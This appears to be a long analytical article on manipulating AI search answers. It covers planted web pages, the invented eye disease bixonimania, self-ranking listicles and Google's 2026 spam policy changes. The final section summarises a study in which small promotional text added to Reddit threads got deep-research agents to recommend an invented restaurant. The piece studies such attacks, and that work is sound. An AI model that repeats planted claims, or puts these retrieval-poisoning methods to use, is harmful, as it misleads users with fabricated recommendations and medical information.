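The 99% figure is weak evidence about how Google handles rare questions. If 1% of searches concerned subjects with no reliable pages, Google could return a planted page for every one of them and still be 99% spam-free. The figure also covers only spam, and a made-up ranking on a journalist's personal website isn't obviously spam.

Ray replied that, by Google's own account, 15% of the searches it receives each day are completely new, and that AI encourages people to ask more specific questions. Few people will ask about hot-dog-eating journalists, but rare questions together make up a large part of what people want to know.

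This is a good answer to Google's suggestion that rare searches hardly matter, but it doesn't show how many searches a planted page could capture. A new search isn't necessarily a data void. Someone who asks for waterproof shoes for wide feet and a wet commute may be the first person to use those words, yet there are plenty of pages about waterproof shoes. A repeated search can also be a data void, as when people look up the same tiny town for years and nobody writes a good page about it.

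The evidence is better for Ray's point about specific questions. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represented real searches, and more often when a query was long or phrased as a question. In one set of 1,000 questions, 86.2% produced an AI Overview, compared with 76.5% when the researchers reduced the same questions to keywords. People who ask more specific questions are more likely to get an AI answer, though this doesn't show that AI makes people ask them.

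Grossman and colleagues also found AI Overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries. This is mildly encouraging, because breaking news often creates a data void. But trending searches are easy to spot because many people make them at once. It is much harder to recognise a problem when one person searches for a subject that only one page covers.

A subject with plenty of reliable pages can also contain a void. For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected a week of Google results in January 2026 on two conspiracy theories. The older one, chemtrails, holds that aircraft trails are part of a large weather or climate modification programme. The newer one treats "15-minute cities", an urban planning model, as an elite plot to monitor and control residents.

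AI Overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory, and they generally debunked both it and the conspiracy theory about 15-minute cities, if briefly. But 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The answers also changed when the query used believers' vocabulary, as in "15 minute city segregation". Planners have written a lot about 15-minute cities, but probably very little that uses "segregation" in this sense. Golebiewski and boyd described the same weakness in ordinary search in 2018.

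Google's spokesperson replied that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query", which is a fair description of how the problem arises. Google was probably right that a data void explains the hot dog answer. But it was less convincing in implying that such voids are too obscure to matter, because people can reach one by wording a query slightly unusually.

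### Hacking, poisoning or ordinary SEO

Germain's headline said that he had hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI. Gizmodo put the word "hack" in quotation marks and called his method a modern SEO trick. It also pointed out that a single page could easily dominate a topic nobody searched for. Nobody had a reason to write a competing page, and hardly anyone would have seen the false answer if Germain hadn't publicised it.

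A commenter on Schneier's blog was harsher, congratulating Germain on proving that "AI drinks from the same toilet the rest of the internet does." The commenter suggested that he next prove that cars explode by filling a petrol tank with Mentos and Diet Coke.

Putting Mentos in a petrol tank, as in the joke, ruins one car, while Germain's page changed the answers that strangers received from a service he didn't control. "Hack" is reasonable in that loose sense, but it's misleading in the stricter sense because he didn't break into anything or exploit a bug in anyone's code. He published a page, and the tools found and summarised it, as designed. A software patch can close a bug, but it's harder to stop a search tool from repeating a web page's false claims while keeping the tool useful.

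The title of Schneier's post, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, mislabels the method. Gizmodo made a similar mistake when it blamed companies for scraping the web and feeding new information into their models without vetting it.

The label suggests the wrong remedy. Even if a company had removed every falsehood from its training data, its model would still have repeated the ranking, because it used Germain's page to answer the question. The company has to deal with such a page when its search system ranks sources or when its model weighs their reliability.

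### Repeating the trick

After the BBC published Germain's article, asking his question again no longer tested the same weakness, because the tools could now find coverage of the hoax. Their answers probably improved as a result, though some didn't suggest much understanding. Google's AI Overview had correctly rejected the ranking, but when Gizmodo pressed for more, it credited the discovery to "a recent study" of fabricated blog posts rather than to a journalist's stunt.

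A fair repeat of the test therefore needs a subject that nobody has written about. Notopoulos didn't have one when she tried to take Germain's hot dog title. A single failed attempt proves little, but hers fits the idea that a planted page does worse when other pages already answer the question, whether or not those pages are true.

Lawrence Hitches, who works with the SEO agency StudioHawk, had more success on a subject with real competition. In *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions*, he says he published a list of the best SEO agencies in Sydney that included his own website. Within two weeks, the site appeared across AI tools in answers to searches for the best SEO agency in Sydney. Hitches noted that traditional SEO rarely works so fast.

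He also saw that his site might have benefited from StudioHawk's established name, which was the main problem with his test. The list wasn't clearly false either, since he does work in SEO. His result suggests that a business can get into AI answers on a crowded subject by publishing a list that ranks itself, but it is weaker evidence on whether an invented business could do the same.

Bogdan Babiak tested an invented brand in an experiment that Search Engine Land published on April 29. *The Experiment That Proved AI Visibility Search Rewards Availability Over Truth* (The Marketing Tutor, 2026) says the brand was placed in a real niche with established competitors. *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?* (Searchless) reports that Babiak's team began publishing pages about the brand in March, then put 825 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The team collected 15,835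 answers in the first month, about 19 per prompt, and all five tools cited the brand.

However, 96% of the brand's visibility came from prompts that already contained its name. Such prompts, like questions about Ulvexa, inherently involve a data void. The brand received far fewer citations for general questions about the product category, where it competed with real companies.

Searchless, which sells audits of how brands appear in AI answers, nevertheless concluded that the fake brand "beat real brands with years of authority on a structural level". The 96% figure hardly supports that, and it is difficult to interpret without knowing how many of the prompts named the brand. If half of them did, the brand was 24 times as visible in those prompts as in the rest, but if 96% did, naming it made no difference. Visibility also does not mean that a tool presented the brand as real, since an answer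 can mention a company to question whether it exists.

The result is still worrying for people who hear of a company before they search for it, such as someone who sees an advertisement for an unfamiliar shop and asks an AI tool whether the shop is trustworthy.

### The eye disease that never existed

An older experiment became part of the dispute in April 2026, when Nature reported on it. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. She says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention on the web into a disease.

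Her team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. The condition's supposed symptoms included sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was screen use. Osmanovic Thunström left plenty of clues that the work was fake. One paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up", the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

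Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports several chatbot answers from April 2024 about bixonimania, the invented disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

Osmanovic Thunström had targeted training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train models. The dates suggest that the early answers had a different source. The first paper appeared on April 26 and the second on May 6, so any answer from April came before the first paper or within days of it. No company could have trained a model on the material and released it that quickly. The tools had probably searched the web and found the papers or the blog posts, much as they later found Germain's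 ranking. By 2026, models could also have learned about bixonimania in training.

If the tools did read the papers, they ignored extremely plain warnings. That is hard to reconcile with Germain's impression that they took his page more seriously after he added "this is not satire." The tools may have read only the blog posts or an extract that left out the jokes, or a page's description of itself may have less effect than Germain thought.

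The wording of the question mattered here too. Some of the answers came from questions that named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses. As in Babiak's test, the chatbots were more likely to repeat an invented name when the user supplied it, and less likely when there were well-documented alternatives. But a person with a persistent eye problem might well keep asking long enough to be told about bixonimania.

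The answers were still inconsistent two years later. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT's answer to Nature in March 2026 was that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, its answer was that the disease was real. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. That may be true on average, but it doesn't explain the second answer.

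The hoax also fooled people. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). The paper cited one of the fake preprints and stated that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". It added that research on the mechanism was under way.

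Cureus retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, after Nature had contacted the journal. *Retraction* (2026) says the paper contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the editorial staff no longer trust the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagree with the decision. Nobody has shown how the reference to the fictitious disease got into their paper. They may have copied it from an AI answer, or found the preprint themselves and not read it.

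Osmanovic Thunström believes the Cureus paper made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, because a peer-reviewed journal looks like a better source than a blog, but she didn't measure it. The paper can't have started the problem, because chatbots were describing bixonimania as real seven months before it came out. It did provide an apparently independent source, and it kept the false claim in the medical literature for 16 months. Google's defence of the hot dog answer rests on the subject being too silly to matter, but bixonimania began as an equally empty subject and ended up in medical advice.

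### AI answers and lists of links

Germain's sources also disagreed with Google about whether AI search is worse than what came before. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the BBC that people think a little more critically when they have to visit a link. Landymore quotes Ray as saying that tricking AI chatbots is "much easier than it was to trick Google two or three years ago".

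Nobody in the dispute had tested the same false page on both AI tools and ordinary search. Ray's claim may be exaggerated for data voids. Golebiewski and boyd's example of the Texas town suggests that ordinary search had the same weakness in 2018, and an ordinary search for hot-dog-eating tech journalists would very likely have found Germain's page too.

On crowded subjects, Ray has a stronger case, because AI search gives pages another way to reach readers. Grossman and colleagues found that, of all the sources used for a query by either an AI Overview or Google's ordinary first page, an average of 18% appeared in both. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit of 55,393 queries, in which nearly 30% of the domains cited by AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results shown with them. More than 97% of clicks go to that first page, so an AI answer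 can show readers a source they would almost never have reached through the ordinary results.

The overlap looks much larger when researchers count popular sites instead of individual pages. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68% of their 100 most-used domains. OpenAI's search tool shared only about a quarter of its top 100 with either. These results are compatible with the 18% figure, since two systems can rely on the same popular sites overall and still choose different pages for a given question.

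Studies conflict on whether Google's AI uses worse sources than ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to use popular websites or government and educational ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) similarly found that, for medical questions, AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often, while ordinary results favoured academic health systems and government services. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 AI Overviews and concluded that the domains they cited were systematically more credible than those on the accompanying first page of results.

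The studies probably conflict partly because of what the researchers counted. A small specialist site can be credible without being popular or belonging to a government, and a commercial health publisher may be accurate. The studies also used different questions. They don't show that AI Overviews generally use worse sources, though the medical result deserves some weight because bad health information can do so much harm.

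*Measuring Google AI Overviews* does agree with Grossman and colleagues that ordinary results were more concentrated on a small number of sites than the citations in AI Overviews were. The wider spread benefits small, honest publishers, but it also benefits someone who posts a false ranking on a personal website.

Ordinary search results can also expose people to conspiracy theories. When Kasianenko and colleagues searched using conspiracy theorists' vocabulary, the results included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. A person looking at a list of links can at least see that a result is a Facebook post, while someone reading an AI Overview may have to check the links to find out where a claim came from.

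Few people do check them. *User First Intelligence* cites a study by Chapekis and Lieb in which users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. This is more relevant to Quintin's argument than the 58% figure Germain used, which concerns the ordinary results below the answer, not the AI's own sources.

Neither figure measures whether people believed what they read. Someone may skip the links because the answer is obviously right, or because they don't trust it and look elsewhere. People also read the short extracts in ordinary search results without opening the pages. To test Quintin's claim properly, researchers would have to show the same false page to some people through an AI answer and to others through a list of links, then ask both groups what they believed. His argument seems likely to be right, mainly because a visitor to Germain's site would see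 whose site it was. The click studies support one step of the argument, that most readers of an AI answer never see the page.

The companies warn users about mistakes to make up for this, but a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help a reader pick out the false one. Kasianenko and colleagues report that a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, despite its defence that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

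In April, the New York Times published a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, had run on AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions with agreed answers, and found that 91% of the AI Overviews were accurate. However, the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers, so only about 40% of all the answers were both correct and fully supported by their links. As Germain had complained, readers who do click the links will often be unable to confirm even a true answer.

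Oumi didn't test what the two sides were arguing about, though both could find some support in its results. SimpleQA's questions have established answers, so the results give little evidence of what happens when the only page on a subject is a lie. The questions also aren't a representative sample of what people ask Google. The 9% of answers that were wrong could have come from misreadings, outdated pages or the model's own inventions, and the score doesn't show whether any came from planted claims. Oumi also didn't measure how often people reach a wrong answer using an ordinary list of links, so the 91% of answers that were right can't show whether AI answers are more or less reliable than ordinary search.

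The measure of support can't detect false claims on planted pages, because it depends only on whether an answer matches its source, not on whether the source is true. Germain wrote on his page that he was the best hot dog eater in tech journalism, and an AI Overview that repeated this and linked to the page would have counted as fully supported.

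## Google's spam rule of May 2026 and what changed after it

On May 15, 2026, three months after Germain's article, Google rewrote the definition of spam at the top of its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The trade site Search Engine Land spotted the edit first, according to Gizmodo.

Google's spam policies set out what a site must not do if it wants to appear in Google's results. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers, whose penalties it calls manual actions. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or be removed from the results. A shop that finds most of its customers through search can lose much of its income this way. Ray says people in the SEO trade believe that ChatGPT uses Google's search results. If they are right, a page that Google removes also becomes harder for ChatGPT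 to find.

Google already banned hiding text from human visitors, stuffing pages with keywords, buying links to improve a site's ranking, copying other sites, and mass-producing pages that help nobody. It also banned placing material on a reputable site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. Google reserves the right to act against kinds of spam it hasn't listed.

Google's definition of spam used to be narrower. In a copy from March 2025, Google described spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The new version covers techniques for getting content featured "prominently". The change matters because a page can influence an AI answer without ranking highly.

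Germain's hot dog page falls under the new wording, since he wrote it to change AI answers. It is less clear whether the page fell under the old wording, because he published one original article on his own site, with no hidden text or bought links, and the article matches none of the practices Google lists. The policy also doesn't mention "best of" lists in which publishers rank themselves.

The policy partly covers press releases. Google treats them as spam if they carry links meant to raise a site's ranking, but it lists press release services among the sites that don't breach its rule on borrowed reputation. If a release praises a Turkish hair clinic and contains no such links, Google would have to decide whether someone wrote it to manipulate an AI answer, even though an ordinary announcement can look exactly the same.

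### Response or clarification

Germain returned to the subject for the BBC in May and interpreted the edit as a response to the problem he had exposed. Google called it a clarification and said its approach hadn't changed. The company said it wanted to make clear that the policies "apply to all of Google Search", including AI answers (PPC Land, 2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, agreed that the edit introduced no new rules. In June, eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) nevertheless called the BBC investigation the trigger.

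The timing does little to settle this. The New York Times and The Atlantic had also published critical articles about AI answers by June, and Google was expanding its AI search features, which would have given it a reason to clarify its rules even without the hot dog claim. Both sides could also be right, if Google clarified an old rule because of bad publicity.

*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says the new language only clarifies rules it already enforced. If so, Germain's page got past that enforcement in February, and the rewording alone is no reason to expect better answers.

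Ray didn't sound reassured, telling the BBC that until better systems exist, people should assume they are "being manipulated". Chatha, the other SEO consultant in Germain's original article, worried about people who follow bad medical advice or unknowingly break a local law.

### Cited but not recommended

Some answers seemed to change that spring. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined 100 questions like "best help desk software", all about business products. She used Claude and a database from Ahrefs to collect Google's AI Overviews for them on April 15, May 15 and June 8. She checked which self-ranking lists each answer cited and whether it recommended the companies that published them.

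Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. Across the three dates, the answers cited 323 self-ranking lists and left the publisher out of the recommendations in 224 cases, or 69%. For help desk software, Google cited a list in which the company Pylon had ranked itself first. The answer left out Pylon and recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, all of which Pylon had named as competitors. The link to Pylon's list appeared under Help Scout.

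Ray concludes that such a list can work as a vote for the publisher's rivals. This is plausible, but her examples don't establish it. Zendesk is a market leader that many other pages recommend, so Google might have named it even if Pylon had never published anything. To find out, someone would have to compare Google's answers with and without Pylon's list.

Ray's explanation for which companies Google recommends is more convincing. In the categories she checked, the recommended companies generally had many more links and mentions elsewhere on the web than the ones Google cited but did not recommend. For "best CRM for small business" (CRM is software for keeping track of customers), the only self-ranking company that Google also recommended was Monday, which has links from about 75,000 other sites. There were exceptions in both directions, and Ray admits it is hard for anyone outside Google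 to know the real reason.

She also noticed new warnings. When she asked about the "real best SEO experts", an AI Overview included a caution that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". Another answer ended with a referral to Clutch, a site with third-party reviews of firms. Claude's answers often carried a warning that spam had affected the whole category. Between them, Germain, Ray and Chatha also saw labels marking some answers as low-confidence.

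No company has confirmed making any of these changes. The warnings about SEO experts come from a trade that publishes a lot about itself, so they may not show much about how chatbots answer questions on supplements or pensions. Claude's warnings also can't be a result of Google's policy unless Anthropic was following it.

### Searching among trusted names

Ray had described a different improvement in April, before the policy edit. She asked GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model available only to paying subscribers, about Google's March core update and watched its searches with a browser extension. The model went through six rounds of reasoning. It added the names of two specialists in Google updates, Glenn Gabe and Aleyda Solis, to its queries, and restricted some searches to Gabe's website and LinkedIn page.

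This makes it harder to get a planted page into an answer, because a search confined to Gabe's website can't return a page from an unknown marketing agency. It should work well when the model can already identify a trustworthy source. It is much less useful in a data void, such as hot-dog-eating journalists or a newly invented supplement, because those topics have no established experts.

Trusted people can also publish false claims. Such a search would favour blogs by well-known experts like Ray. It would probably have filtered out the blogs behind the "Perspectives" hoax, but it could have led to the blog where Ray published her own invented update.

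Most ChatGPT users didn't have this model. Ray calculated that about 94% were on the free version, which then used GPT-5.3. She thinks it is irresponsible to market these products to billions of people while keeping the more accurate models for subscribers.

OpenAI's figures don't show how large the gap was. The company said that individual claims from GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those from GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.3 with web search produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations than earlier models. Those percentages have different baselines and may count different things, so they can't be compared directly, and neither measures how the models handle planted pages.

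### The spam updates

Google can enforce its policy without a complaint, using automated systems that look for spam across the whole index. From time to time it releases a change to these systems, called a spam update. The table lists the spam updates recorded by Google and the trade press, the policy edit, and an unannounced change that Ray inferred from falling traffic.

| Start (2026) | Change | Time to roll out |
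|---|---|---|
| About January 20 | Unannounced fall in ranking for sites with many self-ranking lists | Unknown |
| March 24 | Spam update | 19.5 hours |
| March 27 | Core update | 12 days |
| May 15 | New wording in the spam policies | – |
| May 21 | Core update | 12 days |
| June 24 | Spam update | 2 days |
| August 18 | Spam update | Under 3 days |
| September 24 | Spam update | 2 weeks |
| November 10 | Core update | 2 weeks |

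The June update was the first spam update after the policy edit, which could suggest that Google had begun enforcing the rule on AI answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) connected the update to the edit and cited Cornell Tech research on why manipulation is difficult to stop at the source.

Google said very little about what these updates targeted. Search Engine Journal (2026) reported that Google announced no new types of spam with the August update and published no blog post to explain it. In its own record of that update, Google stated that it applied globally and to all languages, and gave its start and finish times. A site owner whose traffic fell on August 19 could reasonably blame the update, but couldn't tell from this information which practice had caused the drop.

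The September update took longer. In *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th*, Schwartz (2026) thought the update had hit a first wave of sites between September 25 and 27, and possibly a second on September 30. Google finished the rollout on October 8, according to Schwartz's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

In early October, Google also changed its advice to site owners. It called it "critical" for people to check AI-generated content for accuracy before publishing it, and described invented authors as a form of deception. Checking could help prevent the careless copying behind the "Perspectives" story, but it won't stop people who knowingly publish false claims.

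Later in the month, Google addressed companies that let users create pages. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google advised them to keep a page out of search engines by default if the user only means to share it by link. Google also told them to watch for warning signs, such as a few accounts producing a large share of the pages that search engines can index.

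This advice is sensible because newcomers could easily post on many of the platforms that Liu and colleagues tried. If a design tool or an AI app builder hides shared pages from search engines, nobody can use its reputation to get such a page into an AI answer. But the quoted guidance doesn't mention AI answers, and hiding pages by default wouldn't affect Reddit posts or YouTube videos, which their authors want people to find. It wouldn't have affected Germain's personal website either.

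### Ray's October figures

On October 4, Ray (2026) argued in *Prediction* that Google was about to release one of its larger ranking updates. She pointed to the new guidance, remarks by Google staff at an event in Barcelona, her research on self-ranking lists, and four spam updates in 2026 compared with one in all of 2025.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Ray again used 100 queries about business software and found that citations of self-ranking lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%. When an answer did cite such a list, it left the list's publisher out of its recommendations 83% of the time.

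The 83% may not be comparable with the 69% from the spring. The 69% is a share of the cited lists, while Rijo describes the 83% as a share of the answers that cited them. One answer can cite several lists and recommend only some of their publishers. Counted by question, the spring result was already very high. Only 80 of the 100 questions produced an AI Overview, and 74 had at least one answer that cited a company's list without recommending the company. The 83% could therefore be a rise or a fall, depending on how Ray counted.

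A high rate of omission doesn't mean the lists are useless, either. An AI Overview has room for only a few names, and a little-known software company would usually be left out whatever it published. Suppose Google would recommend such a company 4% of the time without its list and 17% of the time when it cites the list. Google would still omit the company 83% of the time, even though the list had more than quadrupled its chance of being recommended.

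The marketing firm Scrunch found a smaller difference of this kind. In *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (2026), Rijo reports that AI answers citing a company's own list mentioned the company 39% of the time and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 19% and 4% for other answers. This doesn't prove that the lists helped, because better-known companies may simply get their lists cited more often. But it makes it hard to argue that publishing such a list generally hurts a company.

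Rijo also writes that spam cycles have "shrunk to 37 days", which is the gap between the start of the August update and the start of the September one. The earlier gaps were 92 and 55 days, so the average for the year was about 61. The gaps between Google's spam updates did get shorter during the year, as Ray says, but 37 days is a single gap rather than a cycle, and three gaps are too few to predict the next one.

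Her forecast of a large update was more accurate. Google started a core update on November 10 and finished it on November 24 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*). In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, Taylor (2026) compared it to Panda, Google's big 2011 update against low-quality sites, and gave advice on finding which templated sections of a site had lost visibility.

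Still, Google releases several core updates a year and Ray hadn't given a date, so her forecast wasn't very risky. Rijo points out that much of her work is for companies hurt by Google's updates.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

Ray's figures can't show this, because her account puts the first crackdown in January, four months before the May edit. Around January 20, at least dozens of sites with many self-ranking lists began losing search traffic. She examined more than 40 of them. Many had hundreds or thousands of articles calling their own brand the best, but most also mass-produced AI content and used other dubious tactics, so the lists may not have been the main problem.

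AI tools may have begun citing such articles less often at about the same time. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that citations of "best of" lists of all kinds dropped by 30% between December and January. Some of the drop was probably due to a preference for newer pages, since lists from 2020 to 2025 lost citations while those mentioning 2026 gained them. But Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, which used 232,000 citations from six AI platforms over 12 weeks, found no sustained decline in citations of self-ranking lists by March. Both companies work in AI marketing, and they counted different things.

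Lists still did well in ordinary search results, however. In his newsletter Growth Memo, the consultant Kevin Indig writes that he compared the results for 2,400 queries over several months of 2026. PPC Land reports that lists made up 55.1% of the top ten results, and that median traffic to lists published by vendors had risen by 38% since the January demotion. (The match with Ray's 38% fall is a coincidence.) A median can rise while the worst offenders lose nearly all their traffic, so Indig's result doesn't rule out a penalty for sites with thousands of lists, but it suggests that Google wasn't penalizing lists in general.

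The dates in Ray's spring study also make it hard to isolate the effect of the edit. One of her three checks fell on May 15, the day of the edit. By the next check, on June 8, Google had also rolled out a core update that began six days after the edit. A change between those checks could have come from either the edit or the core update, and Ray combined the results from all three dates into a single figure. By October, Google had also released three spam updates.

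Some companies may have deleted their lists. Ray notes that Shopify, which had published more than 100 articles naming itself the best option for various kinds of online shop, seemed to be removing many of them. If companies did this because they feared a penalty, the rule could have reduced citations without Google enforcing it. Ray's figures wouldn't show whether citations fell for this reason, because Google changed how it chooses sources, or because AI Overviews cited fewer pages overall.

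Ray's observations also don't look much like the penalty in the policy. Google says that spam may rank lower or disappear, but its AI Overviews kept citing Pylon's list and using it as a source on Pylon's competitors. That looks more like a change in how the model weighs a company's praise for itself. Such a change would be welcome, and arguably better than removing the page, because a company's list can contain accurate information about other products. But Google could have made that change without revising its spam policies.

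A better test would track the same questions every day for several weeks before and after a change, and compare self-ranking lists with independent ones that nobody had edited in the meantime. It would also include ChatGPT, since Google's policy would be unlikely to cause a fall there. Nobody seems to have set up such a test in time for May 15. On the available evidence, Google probably started giving less weight to self-ranking lists in AI Overviews, and the new wording was more likely a public statement of that effort than its cause.

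### Where the tactics go next

Chatha objects that people who want to manipulate AI answers will use other methods, such as paying for reviews on YouTube. Ray's data gives this some support. She found that AI Overviews often cite YouTube, Reddit and Forbes for questions containing the word "best", and did so increasingly during the spring. If Google trusts a company's own list less and YouTube more, a favourable video becomes worth more to the company.

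Paid praise is also harder to recognise than a self-ranking list. Anyone can see that such a list comes from the company at the top of it, but a reviewer who took money may not mention it. Companies also sometimes pay for a good position in lists on publishers' sites, and Indig says Google can't detect these deals because they are made in private. According to Ray, several firms openly sell such placements with no mention of labelling them as sponsored. Google's policy clearly forbids paying for links that improve a site's ranking, but a video can influence an AI answer just by naming the product.

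John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, is more optimistic. In an October interview, he answered a question about using lists and similar tactics to do well in AI search. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports his view that lists aren't inherently spam, but that a site relying on thousands of them is taking a risk. He said people find a trick, write about it, and copy one another until "at some point the systems catch" it. He compared mass-produced AI content to white text on a white background, an old way of hiding keywords that eventually stopped working.

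By November, Google's marketing account was telling chief marketing officers directly that their own content was to blame for their invisibility in search, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*.

History supports Mueller on tricks that thousands of sites copy, because many similar pages give Google a pattern to look for. A single page about hot dogs doesn't give it one, and neither does a video by a reviewer who has a real audience and was secretly paid. Even when Google does catch up, it can take a long time. Ray says self-ranking lists worked for a couple of years, long enough for a company to make plenty of money from them.

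## Tests on subjects that already have real sources, May to September 2026

Germain's hot dog page was the only page on its subject, so AI tools had no other source. But many genuine pages cover subjects such as restaurants in Austin and antivirus software. Between May and September 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether false text still gets into AI answers on subjects like these.

Deep-research agents, which OpenAI and Google both offer, are AI search tools that run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested whether adding a little text to an existing Reddit thread or similar page could get an invented business into such a report.

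### Why different questions lead to the same pages

Someone who adds a comment to a Reddit thread has little need to know how strangers will word their questions. A deep-research agent splits each question into several searches, and questions on the same topic produce overlapping searches. For example, one person might ask how to cancel Xfinity, the internet service of the American company Comcast, while another asks for its customer service number. Both reports may draw on the same thread of complaints. Search engines also tend to favour such threads because they contain detailed first-hand accounts.

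Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap with 176 questions on 11 topics, with between 11 and 33 differently worded questions per topic. They chose topics where community advice is useful and a false answer could make somebody money. They gave the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write the reports.

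Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, and most of those were Reddit threads. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, every agent retrieved at least one of these pages for several different questions. STORM, which searches most widely, had 163 such recurring pages, including 48 about Comcast. On weight-loss supplements, no agent had more than one recurring page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results.

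### Retrieved, then repeated

The researchers wrote software that sat between each agent and the search engine and added promotional text whenever a chosen page appeared in the results. If the page didn't appear, the agent saw nothing unusual. The researchers didn't post anything on the live web.

In the main test, the added text was about 13 words long. Reddit blocks these agents from opening its pages, so they usually see only a search extract of about 25 words from a thread. The addition was therefore about a third of what an agent saw.

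One of the additions praised Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist. When the researchers asked for the best Mexican food near Austin, an agent wrote that Sol Azteca was "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine", according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

In another test, with a longer planted text, OmniThink praised Sol Azteca in its report's introduction. Without the planted text, its report had started with three real restaurants, including Suerte and Matt's El Rancho. The links after the praise for Sol Azteca went to the websites of those two competitors, which contained no evidence for the praise, and the altered Reddit thread was listed separately.

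For an invented name to reach a report, the agent has to retrieve the altered page and then use it. The chance of a mention is therefore the product of two others:

P(mention) = P(retrieved) × P(mention given retrieved)

When the researchers altered one page per topic, Co-STORM retrieved it for 60.6% of questions and mentioned the name of the invented business in 50.6% of those reports, or about 30.7% of all reports. No agent mentioned an invented name without retrieving an altered page.

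| Agent and test | Retrieved | Mentioned, if retrieved | Mentioned, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, short addition | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM, short addition | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink, short addition | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, full thread | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM, full thread | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink, full thread | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

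The study's headline figure of 38% to 51% is the middle column for the short addition. It covers only reports for which the agent had retrieved the altered page. Across all reports, the range is 22% to 37%, which is the better estimate of how often a person asking one of these questions would see the invented name.

For the full-thread test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of promotion at the end. They altered up to three threads per topic. The promotion made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet when Co-STORM retrieved an altered thread, it mentioned the invented name about as often as before. None of the agents filters out parts of a page it has retrieved. OmniThink was the least affected, probably because it writes each section from only the few passages that best match that section.

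Honest pages therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the altered page out of the search results. The agents almost never retrieved an altered page for the questions on muscle-building and weight-loss supplements. When they retrieved one on other topics, they often included the invented name in their answers, even though honest pages appeared alongside the altered one.

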